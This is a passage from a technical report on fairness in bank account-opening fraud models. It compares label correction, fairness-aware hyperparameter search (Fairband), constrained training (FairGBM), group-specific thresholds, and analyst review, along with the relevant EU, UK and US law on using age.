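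The table compares three cases under the normal model. In the first two, all 414 labels were right. In the third, 207 were wrong because they belonged to honest people who resembled other honest older applicants, and the bank identified these people by reinvestigating. Every model flags 5 percent of the people who are really honest. The arrows show the change from the model trained on the old labels to the one trained on the new labels.

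| Labels flipped | FPR, older | True recall | Recall on the bank's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frauds, chosen at random | 9.1% → 4.9% | 49.5% → 48.1% | 49.5% → 48.2% |
| Real frauds that look least suspicious | 9.1% → 5.5% | 49.5% → 48.5% | 49.5% → 59.7% |
| Honest people recorded as fraudsters | 6.5% → 5.0% | 48.0% → 48.2% | 40.3% → 48.2% |

Measured recall does not distinguish corrected errors from hidden fraud. It ends at 48.2 percent both when the bank relabels randomly chosen frauds as legitimate and when it clears honest people who were wrongly labelled as fraudsters. If the bank uses a model to pick the least suspicious frauds to relabel, measured recall rises by ten points while true recall falls. The relabelling removes from the count the frauds that the bank's model would have missed, so the model appears to catch every fraud in the older group when it catches half.

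In the bank's original data, the difference in fraud rates is probably real, because nearly every applicant got an account and eventually a label. Flipping labels would make wrongful refusals more equal but also hide fraud against older people. A bank can equalise FPRs by resampling instead, without falsifying its records.

The case for correction is much stronger at a bank that counts everyone it refuses as a fraudster, as in the simulation in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*. In the test month from the section on measurement, the model wrongly flagged 2,033 honest older people. If the bank counted them as fraudsters along with the 414 real ones, the older group's recorded fraud rate would be 10.6 percent, and 83 percent of its recorded fraudsters would be honest. The younger group's rate, counted the same way, would be 4.7 percent.

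Even then, the bank should aim for each group's true fraud rate rather than equal rates. It can estimate the true rates by accepting a random sample of flagged applicants. To match the younger group's rate, the bank would flip about 1,370 labels in the older group. Even if every flip were correct, 663 honest older people and 2,912 honest younger people would still have fraud labels. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest a future version of their method that corrects only one kind of label, which would suit this bank because only the fraud labels of refused applicants are in doubt.

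## Changing how models are chosen and trained

A bank can change how it selects and trains its models instead of altering its data. The simplest step is to compare candidate models on their false-positive rate (FPR) ratio as well as their recall. A bigger step is to penalise unequal FPRs during training. On the bank's private AOF data, fairer selection raised the FPR ratio from 0.35 to 0.74 but lowered recall by 4.4 percentage points. Fairer training raised the ratio from 0.36 to 0.80 and lowered recall by only 0.7 points.

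### Scoring recall and fairness together

Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the number of trees in a model. Developers usually train many models with different settings and keep the one that performs best. Since models with similar recall can differ widely in fairness, as they did on BAF, developers who choose this way can miss a much fairer model that catches almost as much fraud. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from American census data, where one model was 0.8 percent less accurate than the most accurate model but scored 44.8 percent higher on fairness.

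In their 2021 experiments on AOF, Cruz and colleagues ranked models by a weighted score:

score = α × recall + (1 − α) × FPR ratio.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, one percentage point of recall counts as much as 0.01 in the FPR ratio. At α = 0.75 it counts three times as much, and at α = 0.95 it counts 19 times as much.

A low α can reward useless models. Flagging 5 percent of applicants at random catches 5 percent of the fraud and gives an FPR ratio of 1, so it scores 0.525 at α = 0.5. A model with 68.4 percent recall and a ratio of 0.35, which is typical when a search optimises recall alone, scores only 0.518.

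A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. If the frontier curves outwards, every model on it has the highest score for some value of α, but no α will select models that sit in a dent. Cruz and colleagues found that the frontier mostly curved outwards. A bank that wants a ratio of at least 0.8 can also make the final choice without α, by taking the model with the highest recall among those that reach 0.8 on validation data.

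### Fairband

Training hundreds of models on all the data is expensive. Successive halving saves computing time by training many models on a little data and dropping the weak ones early. In the version that Cruz and colleagues used, each round keeps the best third:

1. Train 81 configurations on 1.2 percent of the training data.
2. Keep the best 27 and train them on 3.7 percent.
3. Keep the best nine and train them on 11 percent.
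4. Keep the best three and train them on 33 percent.
5. Train the best one on all the data.

A configuration that needs more data to do well may be dropped too soon. Hyperband, an existing search method, therefore repeats the process with different starting points, from 81 configurations trained on very little data to five trained on all of it. In total it tries 143 configurations in about the computing time of 24 full training runs.

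Fairband is Hyperband with the weighted score in place of recall. Its automatic version resets α in every round:

α = 0.5 × (average FPR ratio − average recall) + 0.5.

If the models in an early round average 25 percent recall and a ratio of 0.65, α is 0.70 and the search favours recall. If a later round averages 60 percent recall and a ratio of 0.40, α falls to 0.40 and the search favours fairness.

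In the 2021 experiments, Cruz and colleagues compared three ordinary search methods with versions that used the weighted score. The three methods were Hyperband, random search and TPE, which uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next. The search covered five types of model, their settings, and how many legitimate applications to discard before training. The researchers ran each method 15 times, training over 10,000 models in all, and set every threshold to target the 5 percent false-positive limit.

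| Search method | Goal | Recall | FPR ratio | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | Recall | 68.5% | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Hyperband | Recall | 68.4% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Random search | Recall | 68.1% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Fairband, automatic α | Both | 64.0% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random search, α = 0.5 | Both | 62.6% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| TPE, α = 0.5 | Both | 59.2% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fairband, α = 0.5 | Both | 52.6% | 0.81 | 0.67 |

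Compared with Hyperband, Fairband with automatic α raised the FPR ratio from 0.35 to 0.74 on average, an increase of 111 percent, and lowered recall by 4.4 percentage points, or 6 percent. If a fifth of honest applicants are older and the total FPR is 5 percent, this change would lower the older group's FPR from 10.4 to 6.3 percent and raise the younger group's from 3.7 to 4.7 percent.

Cruz and colleagues calculate that the bank would approve 411 more honest older applicants a month. With the overall false-positive rate unchanged, it would refuse about 411 more honest younger applicants. At a fraud rate of 1 percent, it would also miss roughly 30 to 40 more frauds a month.

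The top three rows show that quite different models can have similar recall. Hyperband, which tries about six times as many configurations as random search, gained 0.3 points of recall, but its ratio was 0.10 lower. A bank that searches harder for recall alone may end up with a less fair model whose recall is barely higher.

Fairband with a fixed α of 0.5 scored lower than the automatic version on the measure it was designed to maximise. The first round's data contain only a few dozen frauds, so most models detect fraud poorly at that stage. Such models can still have an FPR ratio close to 1. The fixed α probably kept too many of them and dropped others that would have improved with more data.

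Cruz and colleagues describe the fall in recall for fair random search as statistically insignificant, but it was 5.5 points, larger than Fairband's. With only 15 runs and widely varying results, a real loss can easily fail to reach significance. On smaller public datasets, the chosen models also looked fairer on validation data than on test data. On COMPAS, the American reoffending data, Fairband's ratio with a fixed α fell from 0.96 in validation to 0.81 in testing. It did not fall on AOF, but a bank with few applicants should expect some drop.

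Reducing the gap through selection alone seems to sacrifice a lot of recall. In the normal model from earlier sections, by comparison, reaching a ratio of 0.8 lowers recall by only 0.8 points. The search can only choose among the models it has trained, and most of these learned to detect fraud without regard to age. Getting a higher ratio therefore often means choosing a model that is worse at ranking applications.

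*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) extends the idea to choosing among ready-made classifiers as new cases arrive. One test used a Portuguese bank's marketing data to predict who would open a term deposit. Gradient boosting was 91.9 percent accurate, with a gap of 2.5 percentage points between married and unmarried people in the share predicted to open one. A random forest was 91.3 percent accurate, with a gap of 1.75 points. Learning which classifier to choose as cases arrive would be much harder in fraud screening, where labels take months to arrive and never arrive for refused applicants.

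### How FairGBM trains a model

FairGBM adds fairness constraints to LightGBM. LightGBM gives each application a score f, the estimated log-odds of fraud, which corresponds to a probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ). It builds this score by adding small decision trees one at a time, and fits each new tree to reduce the remaining errors. If a legitimate application and a fraudulent one both have a p of 0.3, LightGBM fits the next tree to lower the legitimate one's score and raise the fraudulent one's, with a stronger pull on the fraudulent one because its error is larger.

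In *FairGBM*, Cruz and colleagues require every group's FPR to be within a small tolerance of the highest group's. This condition is hard to train for because slightly lowering an honest applicant's score usually doesn't change the decision, so the FPR gives the training method no direction for adjusting the model.

The method therefore uses a smooth stand-in for false positives. For each honest applicant it computes

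log(1 + eᶠ),

which is 0.05 when p is 5 percent, 0.69 when p is 50 percent and 2.30 when p is 90 percent. Any reduction in an honest applicant's score reduces this number, and its slope is simply p. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Give every application the same score and set the fairness multipliers, λ, to zero.
2. Calculate how each score should change to reduce the ordinary prediction error plus λ times the gap between the groups' stand-in rates.
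3. Fit a small tree to these changes and add a fraction of its output to the scores.
4. Measure the gap in real FPRs and increase the relevant multiplier in proportion to it.
5. Return to step 2 until the model has the planned number of trees.

Step 4 uses real FPRs because two groups can have equal stand-in rates but unequal FPRs. This can happen because the stand-in averages over all honest applicants, including those far from the threshold.

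For two groups, the formulas amount to reweighting honest applicants while leaving the weight of frauds unchanged. If the older group has the higher FPR, each honest older applicant's weight is multiplied by 1 + λ ÷ (older share of applicants), and each honest younger applicant's by 1 − λ ÷ (younger share). In the base BAF dataset, where 23 percent of applicants are older, a λ of 0.146 makes each honest older applicant count as 1.64 people and each honest younger applicant as 0.81.

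The ratio of these two weights is 2.02, the same as the ratio of the groups' odds of fraud. As with resampling, a flexible model with age as an input would no longer learn the difference in fraud rates, so a single cutoff would give both groups the same FPR in the normal model. Separate thresholds on the original probabilities have the same effect, which is one reason adjusting thresholds can match constrained training.

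FairGBM needs each applicant's age group to calculate the constraint during training, but the finished model can run without that information. In that case, the adjustment also benefits younger people whose applications look like older people's.

The theoretical guarantee applies to a version that picks the number of trees at random for each application. Two identical applications could then get different decisions, which a bank would struggle to defend to a refused customer. Cruz and colleagues found that using all the trees every time gave similar results, although the guarantee no longer holds.

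### Aiming at the 5 percent limit

The constraint holds at one threshold, a probability of 50 percent. An ordinary fraud model gives very few applicants a probability that high. A bank with a 5 percent FPR limit uses a much lower threshold, about 4 percent in the normal model. Equal FPRs at 50 percent do not guarantee equal FPRs at that threshold. The bank cannot train with the right threshold either, because it can only find the threshold that gives a 5 percent FPR after training the model.

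Cruz and colleagues solve this by making the overall 5 percent limit a constraint too, with its own multiplier. This is meant to shift the scores until the 50 percent threshold flags 5 percent of honest applicants. The fairness constraint then applies at the threshold the bank will use.

However, the added constraint only sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate. A model that gives almost nobody a probability above 50 percent already satisfies it, so something else has to push the scores up. Giving frauds extra weight would do this, and in the normal model each fraud would have to count about 23 times. This step is missing from the paper's explanation of the constraint, but anyone implementing the method should check that the false-positive rate at the training threshold is close to 5 percent, not just below it.

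### FairGBM on the bank's data

In the 2022 experiments, Cruz and colleagues trained 100 models with each method on AOF. To imitate a bank that trains fewer models, they drew a fifth of a method's models at random and kept the one with the highest weighted score on the validation month. They did this 1,000 times and averaged the results on the test month. The table shows the results for α = 0.75, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

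| Method | Recall | FPR ratio | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairGBM | 65.9% ± 1.6 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 3.5 hours |
| LightGBM | 61.1% ± 2.9 | 0.67 ± 0.15 | 1.4 hours |
| Grid search | 23.7% ± 3.6 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 21.4 hours |
| Reweighing | 37.4% ± 8.9 | 0.85 ± 0.21 | 10.3 hours |

FairGBM seems to improve fairness over LightGBM, but its apparent gain in recall comes from how the comparison chose LightGBM models, as the results for other values of α show. With α at 0.75, the comparison can pass over a LightGBM model with high recall and a low FPR ratio in favour of one with lower recall and a higher ratio.

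| α | FairGBM recall | FairGBM FPR ratio | LightGBM recall | LightGBM FPR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.7% | 0.90 | 55.8% | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 65.9% | 0.88 | 61.1% | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 66.6% | 0.80 | 67.3% | 0.36 |

When recall has nearly all the weight, LightGBM catches slightly more fraud than FairGBM. That LightGBM model resembles what a bank would deploy today, so it is a useful baseline for the FairGBM alternatives. Compared with it, FairGBM lowers recall by 0.7 points at a ratio of 0.80, 1.4 points at 0.88 and 2.6 points at 0.90. The 0.7-point drop is very close to the normal model's 0.8 points.

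The 0.7-point loss of recall may be partly chance. The standard deviations measure how much results vary with the models the bank happens to train, not chance variation among the applicants in the test month. That month probably contained between 600 and 1,100 frauds, so the standard error of recall was about 1.4 to 1.9 points. Both methods were tested on the same applicants, so the comparison is more precise than this suggests, but the exact loss remains uncertain. The rise in the FPR ratio from 0.36 to 0.80 is far too large to be chance.

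LightGBM's ratio varied widely at α = 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.15 around a mean of 0.67, so two banks following the same procedure could easily end up with ratios of 0.52 and 0.82. Fair LightGBM models with good recall are scarce, and the result depends on whether the bank happens to train one. The average of 61.1 percent recall and a ratio of 0.67 may not describe any single model. FairGBM's ratio varied much less at this α, so a bank could rely on a small search. But at α = 0.95, FairGBM's standard deviation was 0.09, and many of the chosen models would have missed the 0.8 benchmark.

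The other two methods come from Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness software. Grid search trains a model for each of several fixed multipliers and keeps the best one. Reweighing draws the multipliers at random and treats them as another hyperparameter. It differs from the previous section's weighting by group and label, which did well on AOF.

Grid search had an almost perfect FPR ratio but caught little more than a third as much fraud as FairGBM. Its recall stayed between 23.4 and 23.8 percent across the values of α tested, so its ten candidates evidently included no model with high recall. Reweighing reached a recall of only 38.2 percent at α = 0.95, though with multipliers near zero it should almost match ordinary LightGBM, which caught 67.3 percent of fraud. The multipliers in the search were probably too large for data with so little fraud. These methods therefore need careful adaptation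 to fraud screening, and their poor results are weak evidence that FairGBM would beat well-tuned versions.

FairGBM also did well on five large public datasets from the American Community Survey, where the aims were high accuracy and equal false-negative rates for men and women. It balanced these aims best on two datasets and tied with at least one Fairlearn method on the other three. None of these tests limited the FPR.

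### Why yes-or-no methods cannot meet the limit

Cruz and colleagues left Fairlearn's strongest method, exponentiated gradient, out of the AOF comparison. This method trains several classifiers and picks one at random for each case. It returns only a yes or no, based on a 50 percent threshold, so the bank has no score it could use to change the threshold afterwards.

Suppose such a method wrongly flags 0.3 percent of honest applicants. In the normal model, it would catch about 12.5 percent of the fraud. The bank may flag many more applicants, but it does not know which of the rest are most suspicious. If the bank flags some of them at random until the FPR reaches 5 percent, recall rises only to about 17 percent. A model that produces scores would catch 48 percent at the same FPR.

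If the method flags 8 percent of honest applicants, then without retraining the bank can meet the 5 percent limit only by accepting some flagged applicants at random, including people with very strong signs of fraud. It could retrain with different weights on fraud until the false-positive rate happens to be near 5 percent, but it would have to do so again whenever the mix of applicants changed.

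The problem with exponentiated gradient is its output. Its fairness constraint worked well on the American income data, where it reached a fairness ratio of 0.94 with 81.6 percent accuracy, compared with 0.99 and 81.7 percent for FairGBM, although it took ten times as long to train. Cruz and colleagues included a version built on decision trees in their 2021 search on AOF. One of its models reached the Pareto frontier, but Fairband chose a LightGBM model in all 15 runs.

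### Counterfactual fairness on BAF in 2026

A newer approach, described in Dong and Quan's *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026), requires the prediction to stay the same when only the applicant's age changes. Dong and Quan tested this on the base BAF dataset with nine age groups.

Dong and Quan's model is a small transformer, a type of neural network that uses "attention" weights to set how much each input influences the others. It represents each feature of an application as a single number and bases the attention between two features on the product of their numbers. Ordinary transformers also pass the inputs around the attention step, but Dong and Quan removed that route so that age could affect the prediction only through attention. During training, they replaced each applicant's age with every possible age group in turn and penalised any change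 in the attention weights connected with age.

| Result on test data | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Recall | 23.5% | 27.8% |
| FPR | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Average shift in predictions when only age changes | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| Largest gap between age groups in share flagged | 10.0 points | 8.6 points |
| Largest gap between age groups in recall | 85.7 points | 71.4 points |

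The penalty achieved its aim and barely reduced the area under the curve, but large differences between age groups remained. The model flagged about 1.6 percent of all applicants, yet it must have flagged at least 8.6 percent of some age group. About four in five flagged applicants were honest, so the groups' FPRs probably differed widely too, though Dong and Quan do not report them.

The recall gap is a poor measure here. For all six models in the study, it is an exact multiple of one seventh, which suggests that it comes from an age group with only seven frauds in the test data. The apparent improvement from 85.7 to 71.4 points would then be a difference of one detected fraud.

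Counterfactual fairness of this kind does not imply predictive equality, because the imaginary twin keeps every other detail of the application. Any model that never receives age as an input passes the test, but hiding a group from a model can leave its FPR gap unchanged or widen it. Definitions based on a causal model can also account for other details that would have been different if the person had been younger. Dong and Quan avoid such a model because its assumptions are hard to check, and they acknowledge that their method gives no formal causal guarantee.

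Dong and Quan also do not report recall at the bank's limit of a 5 percent FPR, so readers cannot compare their method with FairGBM or Fairband. They used a fixed threshold of 0.12 instead, chosen because it gave a separate LightGBM model the best balance of precision and recall on the training data. The version with the penalty has higher recall partly because it flags more people at that threshold.

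### The missing independent test

No group outside Feedzai seems to have published a test of FairGBM at a fixed FPR. In August 2025, Nasif and colleagues wrote that researchers had tested it only on AOF and the American survey data. *M²FGB* (2025) had already used it as a baseline on four common fairness datasets, including one of Brazilian exam results. Its experiments compared recall and the share of people selected, without fixing the FPR.

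*M²FGB* proposes training gradient boosting models to reduce the loss of the worst-off group instead of making groups equal. When the overall false-positive rate must be 5 percent, both goals lead to equal false-positive rates. At least one group's rate must be 5 percent or more, so the lowest possible rate for the worst-off group is 5 percent, which requires every group's rate to be equal. The goals differ for recall, because a bank can equalise recall by catching less fraud in the better-protected group.

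A test on BAF would be fairly easy to set up because the Aequitas Flow toolkit from Jesus and colleagues already contains FairGBM, the BAF datasets, a hyperparameter search and plots of the Pareto frontier. A fair comparison would give FairGBM and LightGBM the same number of configurations. It should also include LightGBM with a separate threshold for each age group, since FairGBM is worth its longer training time only if it outperforms that version of LightGBM.

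## Changing the decision after scoring: group thresholds and human review

A bank can also change how it uses the scores without changing its model, either by setting a separate threshold for each age group or by asking analysts to review flagged applications before it refuses anyone. In a large comparison that did not use fraud data, separate thresholds matched or beat training the model to be fairer. Analyst review can narrow or widen the age gap, depending on how the analysts judge older people and which cases they receive.

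### Setting the thresholds

1. Score a validation month and split the applications by age group. For each group, compute the false-positive rate (FPR) and recall at every possible threshold, which gives one ROC curve per group.
2. List the pairs of thresholds that give a total FPR of 5 percent.
3. Discard the pairs that fail the fairness criterion, such as an FPR ratio of at least 0.8, and keep the remaining pair with the highest recall.
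4. Freeze both thresholds and test them once on a later month.

If the aim is equal FPRs, the bank can skip the search and set each group's threshold so that 5 percent of that group's legitimate applications score above it. In the test month used in earlier sections, that would mean refusing the 3,815 highest-scoring of the 76,307 honest younger applicants and the 1,129 highest-scoring of the 22,586 honest older ones.

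For a ratio of exactly 0.8, the FPRs would have to be 4.7 percent for younger applicants and 5.9 percent for older ones. Switching from a single probability threshold to these rates would move about 700 wrongful refusals from older to younger applicants. Under the normal model, recall would fall by 0.8 points.

Small groups make the thresholds unreliable. With 22,586 honest older applicants in each of the validation and test months, a threshold set for a 5 percent FPR should give an FPR between 4.6 and 5.4 percent in the test month, if nothing has drifted. With only 982 in each month, the range is 3.1 to 6.9 percent, and at either end the FPR ratio would fail the 0.8 benchmark even though the bank had aimed for a ratio of 1.

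Separate thresholds also make the cutoff jump at the boundary between groups. In the normal model, equal FPRs require cutoffs of 3.4 percent for the younger group and 6.6 percent for the older one, so the bank would refuse a 49-year-old with a 5 percent probability of fraud but accept a 51-year-old with the same probability. A threshold that rises gradually with age would avoid the jump, but the bank would need enough honest applicants at each age to estimate it.

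### When equal error rates require a coin toss

The standard account of group thresholds is *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The method converts any trained score into a decision rule that uses only the score and the applicant's group, without changing the training process.

One fixed threshold per group is enough to equalise either recall or FPR. Equal recall requires points at the same height on the two groups' ROC curves, and equal FPR requires points at the same horizontal position. Equalised odds requires both, so the points must coincide. No pair of fixed thresholds can achieve this at a usable FPR unless the curves meet there.

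Hardt and colleagues equalise both FPR and recall by giving the better-predicted group two thresholds. The bank flags everyone above the higher threshold, nobody below the lower one, and a random share of the people in between. Suppose the higher threshold gives an FPR of 2 percent and a recall of 40 percent, and the lower one gives an FPR of 10 percent and a recall of 60 percent. If the bank randomly flags three eighths of the people in between, the group's FPR is 5 percent and its recall is 47.5 percent. A single threshold with the same FPR might have given a recall of 51 percent, so random flagging lets the bank lower this group's recall to match the other group's without changing the FPR.

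Randomising some decisions can move a group to any point between its ROC curve and the diagonal, so the best recall possible under equalised odds at each FPR is that of the group with the lowest curve there. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the bank bears the losses from poor predictions in any group, which gives it a reason to collect better information about that group.

Deciding applications at random is awkward in fraud screening because a refused fraudster can apply again and may be accepted the next time, unless the bank links the two applications. An honest applicant refused at random has no error in their record to correct. A bank that cares most about wrongful refusals can avoid these problems by using predictive equality, which needs only fixed thresholds.

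Hardt and colleagues also proved that this approach is optimal if the score is the true probability of the outcome. In that case no other method, however it is trained, can do better while satisfying equalised odds, equal recall or any other measure that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups. For a score that is merely close to the true probability, the extra loss under equalised odds or equal recall is at most

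2√2 × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two scores in any group's FPR or recall at any threshold.

That bound is too loose to reassure a bank. If D were 2 percentage points, the bound would allow an extra loss of 0.057. With a missed fraud counted as a loss of 1 and a fraud rate of 1.1 percent, a model that flagged nobody would have a loss of only 0.011. A version that accounted for the rarity of fraud would be tighter, but this one is little help in judging whether thresholds work well at a 5 percent FPR.

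Another of their results limits what anyone can conclude from group error rates. They built two imaginary populations with identical scores, outcomes and groups. In one, the best score adds a person's group to other evidence about them, which looks like profiling. In the other, the best score depends only on something like wealth, which differs between the groups. Correcting the score removes the profiling in the first population and compensates for a real difference in wealth in the second. Because the numbers are the same in both, a bank has to look at what its features mean to tell which of these its own thresholds are doing.

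### Choosing target rates and overriding few decisions

In their 2025 method, Jiang and Dobriban choose a target FPR and recall for each group before changing any decisions. Limits on gaps in FPR, recall or the share flagged are linear in these rates, so a standard linear programme can find the best combination. Precision is a ratio, so limits on gaps in precision are not linear. They therefore fix a common precision for all groups, solve the linear programme, and repeat for a grid of other values.

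Many decision rules can reach the same targets, and the method picks the one that overrides the fewest decisions. In one version, the bank follows a group's threshold most of the time, but for a random share λ of applicants it ignores the score and flags with probability p. The rates become

FPR = (1 − λ) × threshold FPR + λp

recall = (1 − λ) × threshold recall + λp.

These two equations determine λ and p for a given starting threshold. The method tries different starting thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest overrides.

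Jiang and Dobriban tested this on COMPAS and on American income data, limiting gaps between groups to 5 percentage points in the share flagged, recall, FPR and precision. Accuracy fell from 68 to 61 percent on COMPAS and from 79 to 69 percent on the income data. Even a rule that used the test labels reached only 62 and 69 percent, so almost all of the loss came from the constraints.

The overrides affected about 6 percent of decisions on COMPAS and 3 percent on the income data. These figures seem to leave out decisions that changed because a threshold moved, since the same table lists zero for competing methods whose accuracy differs from the original model's. Override rates of this size would be large in fraud screening, where the bank flags only about 5 percent of applicants.

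In another test on the income data, Jiang and Dobriban set a limit of 10 points on the gaps between groups in recall, precision and the share of positive cases among those the model passed over. They approximately met these limits, but the gap in FPRs grew from 9 to 57 points and accuracy fell from 78 to 57 percent. A bank that cares about wrongful refusals therefore has to include the FPR among its constraints.

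### Thresholds or fairer training?

In *FairGBM*, Cruz and colleagues gave two reasons to build fairness into training. Adjusting decisions afterwards requires knowing each applicant's group at decision time, and it can give worse results on some kinds of data. For the second, they cited 2017 work by Woodworth and colleagues, which contains examples where adjusting a finished predictor is not optimal.

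For example, suppose a model can use only one feature, and age predicts fraud slightly better than a mismatched email address. Ordinary training picks age. Everyone in an age group then has the same score, so separate thresholds can only refuse the whole group, nobody in it, or people at random. Training with a fairness constraint would have picked the email address and caught some fraud fairly. The objection holds when a model throws away useful information about people within each group, which a boosted tree model with dozens of features is much less likely to do.

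In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested how often the problem arises in practice. Cruz is also *FairGBM*'s lead author. They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to thresholds in two ways. Researchers usually set thresholds for exactly equal error rates, while the rival methods only had to come close. The methods also started from different models, so a better result might reflect a better starting model rather than a better way of achieving fairness.

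Their remedy for the second problem is "unprocessing". They take a model that someone has trained to be fair, and choose group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible with no regard to fairness. This reveals how good its underlying scores are. The study then ran as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60 percent of a dataset, with 50 random configurations of each of 20 methods. Four of the methods were ordinary ones, and the other 16 combined a model with a fairness technique, including FairGBM.
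2. Unprocess all of them on a validation set and pick the single most accurate one.
3. Give that model group thresholds for every tolerated gap in error rates, from none up to its own unconstrained gap.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on a test set.

They repeated this in 11 settings on six datasets, for a total of 11,000 models. Five datasets came from the 2018 American Community Survey and covered income, commuting time, health insurance, moving house and employment. The sixth was a survey of medical spending. In the main experiments, the groups were the four largest racial categories in the data.

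In every setting, the one chosen model with group thresholds matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. FairGBM and the exponentiated gradient method did best among the other fairness techniques.

Fairness techniques may still be useful despite this result. On three of the five census tasks, the model that was most accurate after unprocessing had been produced with a fairness technique. Its lead may have been due to chance, but a bank could reasonably include such models among its candidates and set thresholds on whichever has the best scores.

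It is unclear how far this applies to fraud, because the datasets do not resemble fraud data. The best models were between 71 and 83 percent accurate, whereas on fraud data a model that flags nobody is about 99 percent accurate. Accuracy also depends on applicants near the middle of the score range, but a 5 percent FPR limit depends on the few with the highest scores. The data came from a single year, so the study could not show how well thresholds work when fraudsters adapt.

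Fairness tolerances also need adjusting when the FPR is this low. Cruz and Hardt illustrate their method with a permitted gap of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which is small when error rates are around 30 percent. At an overall FPR of 5 percent, the same gap would allow rates of 3.9 percent for younger people and 8.9 percent for older people, a ratio of 0.44.

Their open-source package, error-parity, finds the thresholds with a linear programme. A bank could adapt the same idea to its own goal. With F and R for the FPR and recall of younger (y) and older (o) applicants, and the group shares from the test month, it would maximise

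0.626 R_y + 0.374 R_o

subject to

0.772 F_y + 0.228 F_o ≤ 0.05, F_y ≥ 0.8 F_o and F_o ≥ 0.8 F_y,

with each group's pair of rates on or below its ROC curve.

The best evidence on real fraud data is indirect. FairGBM reached a ratio of 0.80 and lost 0.7 points of recall, about as much as the normal model predicts for group thresholds. A bank should therefore try thresholds on its best ordinary model before trying constrained training. The main reason to prefer constrained training is the other one Cruz and colleagues gave, that the bank may be unable or forbidden to use group membership when it decides.

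### Using an applicant's age at decision time

Banks can easily set thresholds by age, because they ask every applicant for a date of birth. Ethnicity is harder to use, because a bank may have no reliable record of it. But fraudsters can choose whose identity to steal, so they could exploit a more lenient threshold for one group. In the normal model, replacing a single probability threshold with group thresholds that equalise false-positive rates would raise a fraudster's chance of success with an older person's identity from 40 to 52 percent. Even before any fraudster noticed the change, about 50 more frauds in older people's names would get through per 100,000 applications, and about 35 fewer in younger people's.

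The law allows different treatment by age more readily than by most other attributes. In the European Union, Annex III of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A model that only screens for fraud is therefore not subject to the Act's strictest duties under that heading, but one that also assesses whether applicants can repay might be.

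Data protection law still applies. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of special categories of data such as ethnicity and health. Age is not one of them, so a bank can use it with an ordinary legal basis if the use is fair and necessary. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it, the person can demand human intervention. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Having an analyst approve whatever the model recommends may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22's restrictions.

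Article 15 of the Payment Accounts Directive (2014/92/EU) bars banks from discriminating against payment account applicants on any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age. The directive does not settle whether separate thresholds or a single threshold would be discriminatory. A bank would need to justify either policy, because separate thresholds openly treat people differently by age, while a single threshold can lead the bank to refuse honest older applicants two or three times as often as other honest applicants.

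In the United Kingdom, section 13 of the Equality Act 2010 allows a business to justify different treatment by age as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It has no such general defence for sex or race, so separate thresholds for men and women would be far riskier. Schedule 3 adds an exception that permits different treatment by age in financial services, but any risk assessment that considers age must use relevant information from a reasonably reliable source. Thresholds that equalise FPRs do not fit this exception well, because they are stricter towards the group with less fraud. A bank might have to rely on the general defence instead and argue that distributing wrongful refusals evenly between age groups is a legitimate aim.

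In the United States, the law that applies depends on whether the account includes credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would cover an account that comes with a credit card, like the one in the bank's private data, but not a plain deposit account. The Act lets lenders use an elderly applicant's age in the applicant's favour, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines elderly as 62 or older. A more lenient threshold from age 62 is therefore much easier to defend legally than one from age 50, the dividing line in most of the BAF studies. The Act also forbids credit-scoring systems from counting an elderly applicant's age against them. It is less clear whether a fraud screen is such a system, so a fairness-blind model that uses age carries some legal risk.

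Recent changes have weakened American law on disparate impact, which concerns neutral policies with unequal effects. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Neither step legalises openly treating groups differently. An American bank therefore faces less federal pressure to close a gap in FPRs, but the same legal risk as before if it closes one with separate thresholds by race or sex. The European Commission also proposed amendments to the AI Act and the GDPR in November 2025, so a bank should check which versions of the American and European rules are in force.

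### How review changes the error rates

So far a flag has meant a refusal. Many banks instead send flagged applications to analysts, who make the final decision. The 5 percent limit then applies to flags, and the FPR for refusals can be much lower.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) simulated such a team on BAF. In its central scenario, a model flagged applicants at a 5 percent FPR. Of every 100 flagged, about 89 were honest and 11.3 were fraudsters. The simulated analysts refused 25 of the honest applicants and 9.4 of the fraudsters. Review therefore cut wrongful refusals by 72 percent but let through 17 percent of the fraud the model had caught.

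In the normal model, review of this quality would reduce the FPR from 5 to 1.4 percent and recall from 48 to 40 percent. Raising the threshold to reach the same FPR would reduce recall to 28 percent. But the researchers built this skill into their simulated analysts. Each decision starts from the true label and then flips with a probability that depends on the application's features and the model's score. The experiment can help compare ways of assigning cases, but it does not measure how often real analysts are right.

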